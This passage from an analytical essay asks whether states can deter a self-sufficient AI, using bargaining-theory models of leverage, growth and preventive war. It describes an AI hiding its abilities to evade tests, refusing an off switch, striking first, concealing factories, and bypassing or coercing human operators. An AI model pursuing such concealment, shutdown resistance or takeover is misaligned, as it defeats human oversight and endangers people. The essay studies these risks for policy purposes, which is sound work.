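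Cotra also sees a route that needs few humanoid robots, in which very advanced AI designs tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee thinks these machines could take decades to develop. If they came sooner, states would get little warning from counting the robots in factories.

### When the AI needs only a few people

An AI could escape most human pressure before it was fully self-sufficient, by directing a limited number of people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He expects the AI would still need tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough.

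Deterrence depends a great deal on how many workers the AI still needs and how widely they are spread. An AI might guard, pay or deceive a thousand workers at a few sites. It would have much more trouble controlling ten million in dozens of countries, and many of them could stop work if their governments told them who they were working for.

Workers also have to act together to have leverage over the AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI bargaining over resources, and finds that identical suppliers lose all their leverage when they compete to sell the AI something it needs. Suppose three mines can each supply all the quartz an AI needs for its chips. If one refuses to sell, the AI can buy from another, so it would be cut off only if all three refused. People can therefore have less power over an AI than the number of them it needs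 would suggest.

### From withholding work to destroying equipment

Mohseni's model includes two kinds of leverage. The AI may depend on what people supply, or people may be able to impose costs on it if bargaining fails. For an AI that doesn't care about people at all, he finds that a deal can leave them better off than before AI existed only if:

x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before. θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people. γ is the damage people could do to the AI, as a fraction of what it could produce. If x = 0.2, θ = 0.7 and γ = 0.1, the right side is 0.4, which is more than x, so such a deal is possible. If the AI becomes fully independent, θ is 1 and the right side falls to 0.1, which is less than x, so the deal is no longer possible.

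This is a stricter test than deterrence, because a threat might prevent a war and still leave people poorer. But the threat to a military AI's infrastructure depends on the same two kinds of leverage, which disappear at different times.

While the AI depends on people, they can stop it without attacking anything. Technicians can stay at home, suppliers can refuse orders and a utility can disconnect a data center. This is usually cheaper than a missile strike and easier to reverse, but it can take months to work and may be unpopular. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss people's own dependence on AI as one reason a simple off switch might not be enough.

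Once the AI no longer needs people, they can stop it only by destroying its infrastructure or cutting off its supplies by force. It would probably have more physical targets to protect than before. An AI that buys its chips doesn't have to defend the mines, chemical plants and optics factories used to make them, but a self-sufficient AI would have to protect every link in that chain or build duplicates. States might also be more willing to attack an industrial zone that had no human workers.

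Such an AI could therefore have a lot to lose. But it would no longer have one important reason for restraint, because it could survive killing everyone, and doing so would remove the only ones threatening it.

### When it can rebuild faster than people can destroy

Binder estimates how fast an economy without human workers could grow. He uses US government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes that robots and AI replace all the labor. Because the economy can manufacture its own workers, it can put nearly all its output into expansion. He finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. The start would be slower because today's economy makes few robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

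These figures assume peace and an economy the size of a large country's, but they give an idea of what states would face. Suppose a self-sufficient AI's industry doubles every year, and states can destroy 100 units of it a year. Whether they can stop it then depends on how large it is when the attacks begin. An industry of 80 units grows to 160 and falls to 60 after the first year's attacks. It falls to 20 the next year, and states can destroy the rest in the third. An industry of 120 units grows to 240 and falls to 140, then reaches 180 and 260 in the next two years despite the same attacks.

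The states' factories could grow too. If the amount they can destroy also doubles every year, the industry of 120 units stands at 140 after the first year and 80 after the second, and the states can destroy what is left in the third. An AI can therefore outgrow the threat only if it grows faster than its opponents' arsenals. Binder expects an automated economy to make a state far stronger militarily, but to make the threat work, that state would need its own AI systems to keep obeying it.

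The example also treats every unit of industry as equally important. In practice, destroying the only plant that makes a part for lithography machines could halt the growth of chip production while leaving nearly everything else intact. An AI that knew this would build a second plant early, so it could become much harder to stop without growing much larger.

Mohseni's γ falls in the same way. If people can destroy 100 units and the AI can produce 1,000, γ is 0.1. Once the AI can produce 10,000, the same attack gives a γ of 0.01.

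### The temptation to strike early

States whose leverage is shrinking have to decide whether to use it while they still can. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, examines why governments fight even though war wastes resources they could have divided. Fearon argues that a country growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it can demand better ones. The weakening country may then attack, even if both countries understand each other's aims perfectly and agree about who would win.

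Suppose states and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 a year, and each future year counts for 90 percent of the year before, so the whole future is worth 10. In a war, the winner would take everything, and the states would lose 2 whether or not they won. This year the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning, so war is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the states. Next year, after more automation, its chance will be 0.5. War will then be worth only 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to the states, and the AI will be able to demand terms that leave them with only 3.

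Even if the AI gave the states everything this year, keeping the peace would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to them. They do better by attacking now. A permanent 60–40 split in the states' favor would be worth 6 to them and 4 to the AI, which is more than either expects from war. But nothing would hold the AI to it after its power had grown. If p₁ and p₂ are the AI's chances of winning now and later, w is the cost of war to the states and δ is the weight on the next year, Fearon's condition for attack is:

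δ × p₂ − p₁ > w × (1 − δ)²

With these numbers, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.02. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.35, the left side would be 0.015 and the states would keep the peace.

Fearon notes that the weakening side in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because they feared what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. States facing a military AI might also fear a later attack, which would give them more reason to act early.

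In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI. He expects unusually large and fast shifts in power, because AI improves with more data and computing, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may help improve itself. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can often bargain through gradual shifts, which makes sudden jumps especially dangerous.

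Gradual shifts may be peaceful because attacking never seems worthwhile in any single year, even though several steps of 0.05 would eventually take the AI to the same 0.5. Automation is likely to work this way. Cotra expects a period in which nobody knows whether the few remaining workers are essential, so states could lose their leverage without noticing.

Some concessions would themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch, which an AI might refuse because accepting one would leave it weaker in every later dispute. People might refuse to let an AI improve itself for the same reason. Giving up its robot factories would similarly weaken an AI, while leaving a port alone would change the balance of power much less. This is another reason to use the threat to prevent particular acts.

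### Should the AI strike first, wait or hide?

An AI that expects an attack may want to strike first. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Peace can't hold if striking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. He doubts that the advantage has often been that large, since European governments had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it more often leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains both first strikes and wars started by a side that is growing weaker.

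An AI on its way to self-sufficiency also has a good reason to wait. In the example, its chance of winning is 0.3 this year and 0.5 next year. Suppose the chance is only 0.15 if the states attack first. If s is the chance that they attack during the year, waiting gives the AI a better chance of winning than striking now when:

(1 − s) × 0.5 + s × 0.15 > 0.3

This holds as long as s is below about 0.57. An AI that trusted the states not to attack would stay peaceful. That would look like successful deterrence, but it would also let the AI grow until the threat no longer worked. If states openly prepared to attack while they still could, they might raise s enough to start the war they feared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects people to try to shut it down.

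The AI could lower s by hiding its progress. Mohseni finds that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such AIs may all hide their abilities, whether or not they share people's goals. Catching an AI hiding its abilities would therefore not prove that it was hostile. Hiding is worthwhile when the AI loses less by it than (1 − η) × V, where V is what the AI gains by continuing and η is the chance that tests expose it. With V at 50 and η at 0.8, that threshold is 10. Hiding would make tests fail in the cases where people most needed them.

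An AI would find it harder to hide factories than to hide its abilities. The post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that others would see ordinary robot factories and attack them before they were finished, and it predicts that an AI would build underground for that reason. But an AI might not need to hide the factories if companies were already building them openly for profit. Nobody would attack a Samsung chip factory just because its maintenance robots worked well. If an AI took over an industry that companies had already automated, it could skip most of the period in which it would have been easiest to stop.

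Cotra and Mohseni therefore want people to measure how much AI still depends on humans, as well as how capable it is. Cotra would like a map of the whole supply chain that shows what people do at each step and how many of them the AI could do without. Such a map would help states judge whether their threat still worked, but it could also alarm them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's theory to states racing each other, warns that more transparency would probably reduce the risk of war but might backfire if a country learned something that worried it more.

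### Keeping people necessary on purpose

States could try to preserve the threat by deliberately keeping the supply chain dependent on people. They could require data centers to need human operators, or ban fully automated fabs and power plants. An AI that still needed millions of people would have to keep them alive and willing to work, and those people could stop it without missiles.

In Fearon's model, an AI has a reason to accept such a rule, because a side that is growing stronger can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. In the numerical example, a rule that held the AI's chance of winning at 0.35 instead of 0.5 would keep the peace. Mohseni advises making such commitments early, because an AI that no longer needed people would have much more bargaining power.

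A rule reserving some tasks for people might barely slow growth at first. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people would move from the other nineteen tasks. But he doubts that governments would restrict robots for long. If one American state did so, factories would move to a neighboring state, and if the United States gave robots up, China could build a far larger industrial base. If a rule lengthened the time a country's output takes to double from 12 months to 14, its output would grow about 20-fold in five years, compared with 32-fold for a rival without the rule. A country that feared war with that rival would find this gap hard to accept.

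Cotra expects companies to automate as quickly as they can, because AI companies are eager to use new technology and face little regulation. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical limits would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. Governments could, however, regulate them more. Lee's view of automation suggests that people may stay necessary for a long time even without a rule requiring it, because replacing them in the last few percent of a job costs too much. If Lee is right, such a rule would be cheap to follow but add little for decades, whereas if Cotra is right, it would matter soon and be very expensive to follow.

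The kind of work people keep also matters. A law requiring someone to press a button before a data center can start gives little protection, because a disobedient AI could bypass the button or force someone to press it. Work that takes many skilled people in many places, such as repairing power lines, protects people better. Even then, if the AI lacked only the robots to do the work, the workers' refusal would give states only as much time as the AI needed to build or seize those robots. The AI could shorten that time by storing spare parts and secretly adapting robots from other industries.

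Keeping people at these sites also makes it harder to carry out the threat to destroy them, because a missile aimed at a fab would kill the workers inside. If states trusted those workers to stop work when asked, they would have less need for the missile. If the AI held the workers by force, the states would have given it hostages at the sites they might need to destroy.
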